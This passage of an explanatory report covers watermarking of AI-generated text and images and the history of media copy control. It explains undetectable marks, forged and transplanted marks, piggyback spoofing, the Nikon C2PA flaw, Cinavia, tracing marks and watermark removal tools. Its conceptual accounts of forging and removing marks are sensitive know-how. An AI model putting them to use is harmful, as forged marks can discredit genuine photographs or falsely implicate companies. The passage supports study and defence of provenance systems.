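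The text is then a copy of the codeword with many errors. Some errors come from the model's predictable choices and others from later editing, and the detector treats both the same way. Substituting a word corrupts only that word's bits. The program can also start marking immediately, because the secret list is the same for all codewords and the detector needs no seed.

Inserting or deleting a word still moves everything after it out of position. Golowich and Moitra (2024) designed undetectable marks that also survive a fixed share of insertions and deletions, even when an attacker chooses the edits. Francati and colleagues proved that no code-based mark can tolerate a higher share of independent substitutions than Christ and Gunn's.

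### Undetectable marks in pictures

Undetectable marking is easier in a diffusion model than in a language model, because the distribution of a diffusion model's starting noise is known exactly. The mark by Gunn, Zhao and Song uses a pseudorandom code to hide a codeword in the signs of the 16,384 starting numbers, and draws their sizes at random as usual. In ordinary noise, each sign is random and equally likely to be plus or minus. The codeword looks the same to anyone without the key, so the finished pictures look like ordinary pictures from the same model. All 16,384 signs remain free even when the prompt has an obvious answer, such as the flag of Japan, whereas a language model that has to name the capital of Japan has almost no choice of words.

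*Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses the sizes, storing a description of the picture's content in them. The system starts from a pseudorandom size that the key holder can recompute, and finds what share of all possible sizes is smaller. To write a 0, it leaves the size alone. To write a 1, it replaces a size larger than, for example, 20% of the others with one larger than 80%. Every rank is equally likely, so swapping ranks leaves the overall distribution exactly the same. The system encrypts the bits before writing them, and adds error correction because the detector can recover the sizes only approximately.

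The proof of undetectability holds even against an observer who has the image model and can request pictures for any prompt, so only the key has to stay secret. This meets Kerckhoffs's criterion, which Craver and colleagues applied to the music industry's marks.

### Quality, single outputs and many outputs

Researchers use similar words for three different properties. *Unchanged quality* means that people, or some chosen test, find marked outputs as good as unmarked ones. An *unchanged distribution for a single output* means that one answer, averaged over all possible keys, has exactly the probability it would have had without the mark. *Undetectability* means that no feasible test can tell marked outputs from unmarked ones without the key, no matter how many outputs were made with that key. Undetectability implies the second property, apart from differences too small for any feasible test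 to detect, and the second implies the first, but neither implication holds in reverse.

Suppose someone asks a model to toss a coin, and the key determines the answer. Averaged over all keys, the answer is still "heads" half of the time, so a single answer is ordinary. But with any one key, the answer is the same every time. Someone who asks 20 times will get 20 identical answers, which would happen by chance in about one of every 500,000 sets of 20 tosses.

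The terms differ between papers. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) uses "distortion-freeness" for its version of undetectability, while Wang and colleagues use the same word for a weaker property that concerns a single picture. Wang and colleagues also warn that "undetectable" is easy to misread, since anyone with the key can still detect the mark.

| Text mark | Unchanged quality | Unchanged distribution for one answer | Undetectable across many answers |
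|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Nearly, with well-chosen settings | No | No |
| Aaronson's rule | Usually | Only if no sequence repeats within the answer | No |
| SynthID-Text with two candidates per match | Yes, in Google's live test | Yes, because repeated sequences stay unmarked | No |
| Christ and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for any feasible test | Yes, if one-way functions exist |

SynthID-Text belongs in the middle because the key and the four preceding tokens determine its tournament. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely after the same four tokens. With the 30 rounds used in the published tests, one of the two words usually gets nearly all of the probability, and that word stays the same across answers until the key changes. Someone who queries the model often enough can notice that it strongly prefers "overcast" after one phrase and "grey" after another with the same meaning.

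*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* also counts the green list and Aaronson's rule as detectable, together with two other published marks.

An undetectable mark protects quality and also defeats attacks that learn a mark from its outputs. An attacker with 30,000 answers, which were enough to imitate a green-list mark, would learn nothing useful about an undetectable one. Even 30 million answers would not help unless the attacker could break the underlying cryptography, so a company would not have to replace the key just because it had marked too many works. AI marks need not repeat this failure of media watermarks, although SynthID-Text, which Google and Anthropic use in some version, does not offer this protection.

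Undetectability does not help a mark survive rewriting. Someone who paraphrases a text does not need to know whether it carries a mark, and the theorem that a long enough random walk removes any mark applies to undetectable ones too. The error-correcting codes tolerate only a limited share of changes. Undetectability also does not prevent forgery. Wang and colleagues point out that a forger can copy such a mark from a single picture into another without learning anything about the key.

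## Forged marks and disputed origins

A rival can undermine an owner's watermark without removing it or learning its key. Craver, Memon and colleagues showed in *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques* (1998) how a false original lets both sides of a dispute "prove" that they own the same picture. They concluded that in certain applications the watermarks of the time could not settle ownership by themselves.

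### Two owners of one picture

Suppose Alice adds her mark *w* to her original *d* and publishes *d + w*. Bob downloads the picture, invents a mark *w′* and subtracts it. As Petitcolas and colleagues describe the trick, he then claims that the result, *d + w − w′*, is the true original and that he made the published picture from it. A judge with a detector that subtracts each party's original gets these results:

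| Test | What is left | Mark found |
|---|---|---|
| Published picture minus Alice's original | *w* | Alice's |
| Published picture minus Bob's "original" | *w′* | Bob's |
| Bob's "original" minus Alice's | *w − w′* | Alice's |
| Alice's original minus Bob's "original" | *w′ − w* | Bob's |

The last two tests would expose an ordinary thief, because the thief's original would contain Alice's mark but hers would not contain the thief's. Here Bob's mark seems to be in Alice's original too, although he has never seen that original. With the 10,000 chips from the earlier example, each mark scores about 100 standard deviations above chance in these two tests, so a stricter threshold would not help.

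Craver and his co-authors proposed deriving the mark from a one-way hash of the original. Bob can then no longer invent a mark and subtract it from the published work to create a false original, because any change to the false original also changes the mark that belongs to it. But Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith (2003), in *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks*, point out that he can try one false original after another until the detector finds the matching mark in the published work. Even at a false alarm rate of 3 in 10 million, which is low enough to prevent accidental matches, this deliberate search takes only about 3 million tries, or an hour at a thousand tries per second.

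Adelsbach and colleagues instead require every valid mark to contain a trusted party's digital signature, so Bob cannot produce even one candidate by himself. Their proof assumes that he cannot get signatures from the trusted party, and it covers only detectors that have the unmarked original. Secure signatures were several thousand bits long at the time. At the 20 bits per second that the record industry wanted, 3,000 bits would fill two and a half minutes of music.

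Petitcolas and colleagues concluded that marks should be combined with timestamps or a notary. If Alice registers her original before publishing it, Bob cannot show an earlier date for something he made from her published picture. The date then decides the dispute, and the mark only links the disputed copy to her original. Jo and Seo warn that researchers working on some neural watermarks still treat an extracted mark as proof of ownership.

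AI companies seldom need to prove ownership, but they can face the same ambiguity when a picture carries two companies' marks. If both marks are simply added to the pixels, the result is the same in either order, so the detectors cannot show which company's model generated the picture and which only edited it.

### Copied marks and borrowed identities

Bob's trick leaves the published picture unchanged, whereas the *copy attack* transfers a real mark to a different picture. In *Watermark copy attack*, Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel (2000) filtered a marked picture to estimate its mark, adapted the estimate to a second picture and added it there. They needed neither the key nor any knowledge of the marking method, and they reported that the attack was very effective against both commercial and non-commercial marks.

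The attack works because a filter that removes faint noise from a picture also removes much of a faint mark, so the difference between the picture before and after filtering contains both. Suppose the difference in the worked example contains the whole mark, plus leftover picture detail with a standard deviation of 3. If the forger adds it to a second picture with a standard deviation of 10, the noise rises only from 10 to about 10.4, and the mark scores 9.6 instead of 10. The forger has to change the second picture about three times as much as the owner changed the first, but the change may still be too small for anyone to notice.

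Digimarc's PictureMarc, which came with Adobe Photoshop, was easier to misuse. Petitcolas and colleagues report that each customer had a public ID and a two-digit password, so anyone could impersonate a customer after at most 100 guesses. In 1997 an anonymous attacker used a debugger to switch off the password check altogether. By altering the program further, an attacker could replace an existing mark with another customer's, or change a label that said whether the picture was suitable for children. A longer password would have stopped the guessing but not the debugger attack. The proposed remedy was an online service that shares a secret key with each customer and puts a kind of digital signature in the mark. AI companies already have something close to this, since they apply their marks on their own servers.

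### Why a false mark matters more for AI

False marks did little harm in copy control. Under a late-1990s plan for DVD, recorders would refuse to copy videos marked "never copy" and freely copy unmarked home videos. Forging that mark would only have made a video harder to copy.

A false AI mark can make people dismiss a genuine photograph of a crime or a politician. This adds to what researchers call the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when the public knows that any recording might be fake. A false mark can also make a company seem responsible for a threat or a racist text that its model never generated. Zhao and colleagues list showing whether harmful content came from the model people blame for it as a use for watermarks, but this only works if the marks are hard to forge.

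People can draw a false conclusion from an AI mark in three situations:

- *A transplanted mark.* Someone puts the mark on content that the model had nothing to do with.
- *A changed meaning.* The model wrote the text or made the picture, but someone then altered it so that it says or shows something else, and the mark survived.
- *An honest edit.* A person wrote the text or took the photograph and used AI only to correct or retouch it.

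Article 50 of the AI Act covers content that AI has "generated or manipulated", so a mark on an honestly retouched photograph can be accurate and legally required. Anyone who reads that mark as proof that the scene never happened is mistaken. A dishonest person can easily exploit this mistake to discredit a real photograph, by having a company's own tool make a trivial change and then circulating the marked version. No defence against forgery can catch this, because the mark is real.

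### Transplanting a mark from one picture

Forging a text mark usually requires learning its rule from many outputs, as Jovanović and colleagues did with 30,000 answers. But one marked picture is enough to forge a mark in a diffusion model's starting noise, because anyone with a similar model can run that model backwards, as the detector does, and recover the noise. The forger can then generate a new picture from the recovered noise with a different prompt, or make small changes to a real photograph until the detector would recover nearly the same noise from it.

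Wang and colleagues tested both methods on two undetectable marks, Gunn, Zhao and Song's and a successor to Gaussian Shading. For each mark and each of two prompt collections, they made 1,000 new pictures and altered 100 photographs. When the forger had the same model as the company, the detectors accepted 92–97% of the new pictures and 99–100% of the photographs. When the forger had an older model, they accepted 69–87% and 98–100%. The detectors' false alarm rate was at most one in a million, but that rate covers only accidental matches.

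The researchers did their own marking on open models and did not test SynthID. Marks added to finished pictures are also vulnerable. *Evaluation of Security of ML-based Watermarking* (2024) applied copy and removal attacks to a leading mark that relies on a neural network's internal description of a picture, and judged such methods' security to be brittle.

### Edits that keep the mark and change the meaning

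Someone can change the meaning of a marked text without a key, a model or any knowledge of the mark. An and colleagues describe *piggyback spoofing*, in which someone changes a few words of a marked text to reverse its message, or inserts hate speech. If someone inserts the word "not" in three places in the 200-word green-list passage with a score of 4.24, the passage may now advise patients not to take their medicine. Each insertion adds one word that is green only by chance and spoils the check on the next word, so the expected score falls to 4.15, and the detector still finds the mark.

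Any watermark that survives editing also lets a forger alter marked text without losing the mark. A detector that tolerates ten changed words to allow for honest editing also accepts every harmful text within ten words of a marked one. Making the watermark undetectable doesn't prevent this, because the forger leaves most of the marked words in place. Counting changed words more accurately wouldn't help either, since correcting a typo and adding "not" each change one word. To treat those edits differently, the detector needs some measure of meaning.

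According to An and colleagues, standard programs that turn a sentence into a numerical summary of its meaning often miss large changes in meaning caused by small edits. They trained their own system, which chooses the green list by meaning so that such edits destroy the mark. During training, the network could have earned a high reward by giving a low score to any text containing hate speech, marked or not, which would have made it a hate speech detector. To prevent this, the researchers made the same malicious edits to unmarked texts and rewarded the network for giving those a neutral score.

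A company can also avoid the conflict by using the two tests that Zhao and colleagues propose, one tolerant and one strict. A digital signature can serve as the strict test. In Bileve, a text mark that Wang and colleagues discuss, the words carry both an ordinary mark and a signature of the text. If the detector finds the mark but the signature fails, it reports tampering. This result doesn't show whether someone changed a comma or inserted a false claim. The method also alters the model's choice of words.

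*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* also puts a signature into the words. Only the company can produce it, but anyone can check it with the company's public key. In 1998 Petitcolas and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to make a mark that everyone could read and no one could remove. A signature in the text prevents forgery but not removal. It also needs a lot of text. Common signatures today are about 512 bits long, so a text with one bit of free choice per token needs at least that many tokens to carry one, even without error correction.

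### Tying a picture's mark to what it shows

Researchers have tried to tie image watermarks to the picture's content so that a mark fails when someone moves it to another picture. SemBind does this by making the signs of the starting noise values depend on what the picture shows. Other defences leave the mark unchanged and look for anomalies in the noise the detector recovers. G-Cos measures how much that noise differs from the noise the company originally used across the whole grid, while L-SPD measures the difference in small regions. PGID-F refines the recovered noise and reports a forgery if the mark then disappears.

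Wang and colleagues compared these with their own scheme, Tripwire-WM, which they published in November 2026. The table gives their results for a forger who has the company's own model. The ranges cover both marks and both sets of prompts.

| Defence | New pictures with a transplanted mark accepted | Real photographs with a transplanted mark accepted | Genuine AI pictures reported as forged after blurring |
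|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92–97% | 99–100% | Makes no reports |
| SemBind | 17–61% | 9–55% | Makes no reports |
| G-Cos | 62–76% | 92–98% | 96–98% |
| L-SPD | 66–83% | 98–100% | 0.2–3% |
| PGID-F | 45–78% | 76–98% | 57–83% |
| Tripwire-WM | 1–13% | 0% | Under 1% |

The anomaly tests do badly because a forger with the right model recovers the noise almost exactly, while an innocent blur disturbs it. Tripwire-WM looks for a contradiction instead. It works in four steps:

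1. The program generates a draft picture from the prompt.
2. A secret neural network reduces the content of the draft to a 128-bit description.
3. The program writes this description into the sizes of the starting numbers, whose signs carry the ordinary mark, and generates the final picture from them.
4. The detector reads the description back and compares it with what the picture shows.

A forger who moves the noise to another picture moves the description with it. If the description is "dog on a beach" and the picture shows a burning building, the detector reports a forgery. The signs also contain a serial number, which the company can use to find the picture the forger took the mark from. If the detector finds the mark but can't read the description, usually because of heavy processing, it returns "unverified" instead of reporting a forgery.

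Tripwire-WM flagged 78–94% of the new pictures and 98–100% of the photographs as forged, and it accepted at least 99% of unedited genuine pictures. SemBind rejects forgeries as if they were ordinary unmarked pictures, so the company doesn't learn that anyone is attacking its mark. Tripwire-WM has to run the model a second time for every picture, which took six seconds instead of three.

The method's weak points are its description of the picture and its reliance on a secret network. The description distinguishes a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, so a forger who keeps the scene and swaps one person for another may pass. On the harder set of prompts, the detector accepted about a quarter of forgeries whose prompts were very similar to the source picture's. When the forger had a copy of the secret network, the detector accepted up to 83% of forgeries. An extra check reduced this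 to zero, but the researchers did not test it against a forger who had adapted to it.

The scheme also assumes that forgers cannot query the detector. A company that offers the public a free detector would have to limit queries.

Marking each output with a randomly chosen key makes the mark harder to learn from many outputs, and it can also help the company detect forgeries. A forger who estimates the mark from many outputs mixes the patterns of several keys, so the forgery may match more than one. A genuine picture should match only one, so the company can flag any picture that matches more. This doesn't catch a forger who copies the mark from a single picture, because that mark comes from a single key.

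Gloaguen and colleagues developed a comparable test for text, which looks for the traces that forgers leave when they learn a mark from samples. These forgers learn the rule better for common phrases than for rare ones, so their mark may be suspiciously uneven. The test has little evidence to detect when someone edits a real output to reverse its meaning, because the remaining words came from the model and carry its genuine mark.

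### True signatures on false pictures

The copy attack fails against signed metadata because the hash in the signed bundle matches only one file. Fritz considers forgery practically infeasible if companies manage their private keys well.

Metadata can also account for honest edits, because it can record that a camera took a picture and an AI tool later retouched it. If somebody falsely marked a photographer's picture as AI, the photographer could produce the signed original, which the forger cannot alter unnoticed. That defense is only as reliable as the camera's signature, however. Fritz points out that C2PA doesn't require anyone to verify the statements in the metadata, so even metadata with a strong signature may be false.

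On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. It aimed the service mainly at news organisations and others who need a high level of trust. Within days Adam Horshack, a photographer, found a way to make the camera sign pictures it should not have signed, without breaking any cryptography. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he got round the authenticity check by misusing the camera's multiple-exposure function, which combines several exposures in one picture.

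In a notice of 5 September, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), Nikon announced that it had suspended the service but did not describe the fault. In a later e-mail to users, included in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), it mentioned "a technical issue" confirmed on 4 September and said that it would stop issuing certificates. Nikon also confirmed that it would revoke every certificate issued until then, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

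Revoking a certificate works only if the programs that check signatures look for revocations. Horshack showed that other verification sites still accepted the falsified pictures, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Fritz criticises the C2PA specification for allowing a signature to remain valid even if its certificate has expired or been revoked. Revoking all certificates also weakens the evidence for genuine photographs that the same cameras signed.

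Even a camera without such a flaw will put a valid signature on a photograph of a screen showing an AI picture. Sony tries to prevent this by recording depth. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company can verify that a camera captured a three-dimensional subject rather than an image on a screen. As of December 2026, the service covers still photographs but not video, and a depth check cannot reveal that someone staged the scene.

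## Copy control, missing marks and the uses where watermarks lasted

A mark that survives every attack is still useless if nothing looks for it. Copy control, the hardest job that media companies gave to watermarks, depended on three steps:

1. The publisher puts a mark in the film or song.
2. Every player and recorder looks for the mark.
3. Every device that finds the mark obeys it, for example by refusing to copy.

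The publisher controls only the first step. The later steps depend on device makers, who pay for the detector and gain little from it, and on buyers, who may prefer a device without one. Film and music companies tried three large schemes of this kind, and each ran into trouble at a different point.

### The DVD mark that never reached the shops

In 1996 film studios, electronics makers and computer companies formed a working group to protect films on DVD. Bloom, Cox and colleagues, some of whom worked for companies with competing watermarks, described the plan in *Copy Protection for DVD Video* (1999). The group decided that protection should be voluntary. Anyone could build a player without it, but that player could not unscramble commercial discs. To get the unscrambling keys, a manufacturer had to sign a licence that required the rest of the protection too.

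The watermark was meant to protect films that were no longer scrambled. If someone recorded the picture from a player's output, the copy-control bits in the file would be lost, but the mark would remain. A recorder that detected a "never copy" mark would not record. A player that detected one on an unscrambled recordable disc would treat the disc as pirated and not play it.

Pirated discs would then play only on unlicensed machines, and commercial discs only on licensed ones. The designers relied on the expense of owning both kinds of machine. The licence would also forbid machines that could play both kinds of disc, but Bloom and colleagues admitted that nobody could enforce this on personal computers.

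Some broadcasts would allow one copy but no copies of that copy. The recorder therefore had to change the film's status without containing a full embedder, which would have been expensive and useful to attackers. One proposal used a *ticket*, a random number *T* that travels with the film, and a one-way function *F*:

1. The broadcaster puts *F(F(T))* in the watermark and sends *T* alongside the film.
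2. The recorder applies *F* once and stores *F(T)* on the disc.
3. The player applies *F* again and gets *F(F(T))*. This matches the watermark, so the film plays.
4. A second recorder connected to the player receives *F(F(T))*. Applying *F* again can no longer produce a match, so it refuses to record.

Nobody can compute *T* from *F(T)* to regain the lost copy. But the ticket is metadata, and some broadcast channels would have dropped it. Bloom and colleagues disagreed among themselves about how serious this was.

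The detector also had to be very cheap, so drive makers wanted it to fit into unused space on existing chips. That space was about 30,000 logic gates, too few to store a frame of video. False alarms also had to be very rare. Bloom and colleagues imagined a couple who could never watch their wedding video, and a Super Bowl that nobody could record because one scene triggered the detector.

Eleven companies submitted proposals in 1997, and by 1999 two rival coalitions remained. According to Widescreen Review, both coalitions' watermarks passed tests of robustness, security, invisibility and false alarms. The coalitions made a joint bid in November 2001.

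The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the scrambling system, missed its own deadline of 1 August 2002 for choosing a watermark. CDRinfo's *Industry blamed for missing content-protection deadline* reports that an executive of the Motion Picture Association of America said the computer industry had withdrawn its support "at the eleventh hour", while people in the computer and electronics industries said none of the proposals had proved viable. A Microsoft lawyer who voted against the mark thought it cost too much for what it offered, and mentioned an earlier proposal that would have stopped the Xbox from playing DVDs.

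It is hard to say whether the signal was good enough, because the public never had a chance to attack it. The scheme failed because the companies that would have had to build detectors did not agree that detectors were worth the cost.

### Detectors in every DVD-Audio player

The music industry got further with DVD-Audio, a high-quality disc format that went on sale in 2000. The specification required every device to detect a mark from Verance, one of the companies in the SDMI challenge. Stereophile's *TIJ Seeks Protection* reports Verance's count of 15 manufacturers and more than 40 models. A player would stop if it found the mark on a disc without valid encryption keys. This was easier to arrange than for DVD video because the format was new and nobody owned an older player without a detector.

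Record companies could choose whether to mark their music. Stereophile's *Watermarking* predicted that the major labels would do so and that the specialist labels would refuse, because audiophiles objected to anything that might affect the sound.

In 2005 people got round the encryption with a modified software player that saved the decrypted music. Any mark was still in the sound, and detectors were in place, but an ordinary music program didn't check for it. A free program that could detect and neutralise the mark appeared in 2009, but by then it hardly mattered, because listeners had moved to downloads and DVD-Audio had never sold well.

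### Cinavia and the players that ignored it

Verance's next mark, Cinavia, is the best test of copy control because it combined a robust signal with compulsory detectors. It is embedded in a film's soundtrack and carries only about three bits every 15 seconds, a hundredth of the rate the record industry asked for in 1997. At 48,000 samples per second, that leaves 240,000 samples for each bit.

Cinema soundtracks and Blu-ray discs carry different versions of the mark. A home player stops playback if it detects the cinema version, because it should never encounter one. If it detects the Blu-ray version without the encryption of a genuine disc, it mutes the sound.

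Ganesh tested Cinavia detection on a PlayStation 3 for *Cinavia DRM* (2012). Two films copied from Blu-ray, with the sound and picture compressed again, set off the detector, one within a minute and the other after more than 20 minutes. A noisy clip filmed in a cinema, probably with a microphone for the sound, stopped playing within seconds.

The mark was also difficult to remove. According to TechSpot's *Clever anti-piracy tech Cinavia finally gets beaten*, people first exploited bugs in the players, then cut out the marked parts of the sound, which harmed the audio quality. Later a software company claimed to remove the mark without a noticeable difference. Digital Digest's *Cinavia Anti-Piracy Protection Cracked?* reported such a claim in May 2014, more than two years after detection became compulsory.

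The players were a much weaker point. CDRinfo's *Audio Watermark Licensing Started For Blu-Ray and HD DVD* reports that Verance began to license the mark for high-definition discs in 2007, but that the players of that time did not check for it. A later rule required players to check, but it covered only those that manufacturers submitted for certification after 1 February 2012, and shops could keep selling older models. More importantly, the rule was part of the licence for decrypting Blu-ray discs, which a company did not need if its device only played video files.

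Ganesh pointed out that a $40 media player or a free computer program would play the same pirated film without interruption. He thought Cinavia was effective only when someone bought a counterfeit disc believing it was genuine, and he had never heard anyone call pirated Blu-ray discs a problem. But Cinavia did inconvenience people who had copied their own discs to a hard drive.

Verance's *Cinavia* describes the product much more favourably. The company claims that over 300 million devices contain the detector, that half of Hollywood's output carries the mark, and that the mark generates over 10% in additional sales. The number of devices is plausible, since the licence required manufacturers to include the detector. Verance offers no study to support the sales figure, and calculating it would require knowing what the same viewers would have bought without the mark.

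### One clean copy and one willing player

Biddle, England and colleagues, all at Microsoft, had predicted much of this in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

- Some of the people who get a widely distributed work will be able to copy it.
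- People will copy a work if they can and it interests them.
- Fast connections link those people.

Suppose a million people buy a film, and only one in 100,000 can and will break its protection. About ten clean copies should appear, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 22,000. If everyone who receives a copy passes it on to three new people, a single copy reaches more than a million people in 13 rounds, and only the person who broke the protection needs any skill. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002) called this "break once, infringe anywhere".

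Watermarks were supposed to make the copies unplayable. Biddle and colleagues replied that a player with a detector is "strictly less useful" than one without, so people would avoid it unless the law required it. Encryption does not have this drawback, because the ability to decrypt protected films adds to what a device can play, while a watermark detector can only restrict it.

They expected compulsory detectors to fail as well. Most marks require every detector to hold the same secret key, which somebody would extract. On a computer, people could replace a software detector. A detector built into a chip would be ineffective "within days of deployment", even though people expect to keep their hardware for years.

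Later events support the claims about players better than the claims about signals. Cinavia's watermark resisted removal for years, even with detectors in people's homes, but pirates did not need to remove it as long as viewers could buy a player that ignored it.

Biddle and colleagues thought that even weak protection can be highly effective if people share only within small, isolated groups, because a clean copy made in one group never reaches the others. They advised sellers to compete with piracy on convenience and price, and thought sellers would probably earn more from unprotected works. Later experience supported the advice about convenience. By 2012, as Ganesh noted, people with fast connections often preferred streaming to discs that opened with trailers and copyright warnings. But the streaming services kept strong protection on their high-definition films, so convenience mattered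 more to customers than getting unprotected copies.

### Audience meters, cinemas and preview copies

Watermarks did much better in jobs that did not require the cooperation of every player.

Nielsen, for example, measures radio audiences in the United States with inaudible codes that stations put in their broadcasts. A panel of listeners carries small meters that pick up the codes, and advertisers and stations have set prices by the results for years. The codes need other sound to mask them, and some stations suspected that the meters were missing their listeners during speech or quiet music. Around 2014, stations began buying a processor that made the code in their own broadcasts easier to detect, and in 2015 Nielsen strengthened the code itself.

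Digital cinemas mark films to trace illegal recordings. The major studios' specification for cinema equipment calls for a 35-bit message in every five minutes of film. Sixteen bits give the time to the nearest quarter of an hour, which takes 35,136 values to cover a leap year. The other 19 identify the equipment, with room for about 524,000 serial numbers. If a recording from a cinema appears online, the studio can find out where and when it was made, but not who made it.

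Tracing marks serve a different purpose from Cinavia, even though both can be in the same film. *Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks* explains that sound engineers add Cinavia during post-production so that players can block copies. Tracing marks go in during the screening and help only after a theft.

Studios also mark the preview copies they send to critics and awards voters before a film's general release. In 2004 marks in leaked copies led investigators to an actor in the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which expelled him. O'Neill reports in *Pirates are erasing watermarks on Oscar movie screeners* that leakers caught through watermarks have received sentences of up to a year in prison. Pirates had also learned to erase some marks, and many copies of Oscar-nominated films were appearing online.

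Film festivals now use tracing marks for online screenings. The Sundance festival warns viewers that it can trace leaks to individual accounts, according to Film Threat's *How Streaming Platforms Are Fighting Film Piracy*. In live sport, a mark can identify the subscriber whose decoder feeds a pirate stream, so the broadcaster can cut off that account during the match. TorrentFreak points out that tracing can deter people from leaking a film but can't stop a leak that has already happened.

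It is hard to say how much piracy these marks prevent. NexGuard, which supplied tracing marks to all six major Hollywood studios, told Streaming Media that it had no figures on effectiveness and guaranteed nothing. The studios still bought its embedders, at $25,000 each. NexGuard argued that piracy cost so much that even a small reduction would pay for the marks. The successful traces show that the method can work, but studios have little reason to publicise the leaks they failed to trace.

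### Yellow dots

Many colour laser printers add tiny yellow dots to every page. In 2005 the EFF decoded the dots from one Xerox series and found that they recorded the date, the time and the printer's serial number. The dots are a visible pattern rather than a change to the host, but they do the same job as a tracing mark. They lasted because most people never knew about them.

A 2017 case shows how hard it is to measure the dots' value. A news site published scans of a secret report from the US National Security Agency, and outsiders soon read the date and the serial number from the dots. According to the FBI's affidavit, the agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and one of them had emailed the news site from her work computer. The dots would have supported the case, but the investigators may not have needed them. In 2018 researchers in Dresden released a program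 that hides the dots by adding more of them.

### Why these uses lasted

In all these uses, one organisation or a small group controls the mark and keeps the detectors for itself, except that Nielsen gives detectors to its panel members, who are not trying to erase the code. Biddle and colleagues expected tracing marks to have fewer problems than copy control because a publisher can use any secret method and never has to put a key in millions of players. Without a detector, a leaker who tries to erase the mark cannot test whether it has gone.

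A film is also less likely to leak when fewer people receive it. At the odds in the earlier example, a film sold to a million buyers is almost certain to leak, while one sent to 1,000 reviewers has only about a 1% chance of reaching someone able and willing to break its protection. Reviewers may be more or less honest than the average buyer, but there are few enough of them to investigate one by one.

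Holders of marked work differ most in how much reason they have to remove the mark. Radio stations want to keep it, and most people who print a page do not care. Someone who leaks a preview copy has a strong reason to erase it, and preview copies are the ones from which pirates did erase marks. The marks still help studios, which do not need to catch every leaker. Tracing one leak in five may deter other leakers, but if a copy-control mark blocks only one player in five, pirates can use the others.

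### The chain for AI content

Labeling AI content depends on a similar chain of steps. The company that runs the model has to mark the output, the mark has to reach the platform where people see it, and the platform has to look for the mark and show a label. If each of the three steps works 80% of the time, only about half of AI content gets a label.

Open-weight models are the clearest gap in the first step. A company can add a mark in the software it publishes with the model, but users can change that software. For Stable Diffusion, a popular image model, removing the mark took an edit to one line of code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* (2024). Developers can also train a mark into the model's parameters, which makes it harder to switch off, but in 2024 no known technique was guaranteed to survive when somebody adapted the model. Even a perfect technique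 would not affect unmarked models that people have already downloaded, much as the 2012 rule did not affect older Blu-ray players.

Many companies that run models on their own servers did not mark their output either, at least before the EU duty applied. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Missing the Mark*, examined 50 widely used image generators. They judged that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% adequately labelled deepfakes for viewers. These figures count generators rather than pictures. The largest companies produce far more pictures than a small app does, so the share of AI pictures with a mark may have been much higher than 38%.

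Platforms did poorly at labelling AI content in two tests from October 2025. The *Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see the note. The news outlet Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on several large platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them. Many of the companies had publicly promised to label such content. The tests do not show how platforms behave now that the EU duty applies, and a missing label could mean that the platform lost the mark, failed to look for it, or found it and did nothing.

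Platforms matter even more when the picture has no visible label. In August 2026 Google began letting users remove the visible marks from AI content (Bonk, 2026, *Google Will Now Allow Users To Remove Visible Watermarks From AI Content*). The invisible SynthID mark stays, but viewers benefit from it only if they or the platform check for it.

### Demand for removal tools

The response to Anthropic's announcement of its text watermark in August 2026 showed that some users don't want their text marked. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*, reports that some subscribers cancelled and that US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week. The most popular removal tool took its developer about five hours to build. Its stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which roughly measure interest, rose from more than 4,500 on 13 August to more than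 14,000 by 19 August.

These figures measure demand for the tools, not whether they work. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that nobody could verify whether the tools worked as claimed, because Anthropic had not released a detector. Many tools removed only metadata or hidden characters, which does not affect a mark in the choice of words. Removing that kind of mark requires rewriting much of the text, and the developer of the most popular tool admitted at first that this part did not work yet. Six days after the SC Media article, Stanciuc described a version that does rewrite the text, but with no guarantee that this removes the mark.

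The tools' users can't check whether they have removed the mark, a problem Biddle and colleagues described for people who try to erase a tracing mark. This uncertainty may deter a cautious student more than the strength of the mark does. It will last only as long as people trying to remove the mark can't use Anthropic's detector, and OpenAI's own tests of textGrain suggest that a thorough rewrite often removes the mark anyway.

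Some people who object to the mark have nothing to hide. The developer of the most popular tool supports attribution but dislikes a mark that doesn't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it helped edit. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a tool should always choose the best word. He accepts the compromises a model makes for speed and cost because he benefits from them, but he gets nothing from one that hides a clue about where the text came from.

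Gruber's complaint resembles the argument that a detector makes a player worth less to its owner, but a watermark reduces the value of text by less. He describes the mark as a green list, but Anthropic uses a version of Google's tournament method, which can leave the average probabilities unchanged. Users noticed no loss of quality in Google's live test. But Gruber is right that the mark has no obvious benefit for the person paying for the text, which gives some users a reason to look for a way around it.

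### Where AI differs from copy control

One person who removes the protection from a film can supply everyone, because a pirated copy is as good as any other. By contrast, a student who removes the mark from an AI-written essay doesn't remove it from anyone else's. Removal tools and unmarked models can spread, but each user has to find and use one, and accept a rewritten text or perhaps a weaker model.

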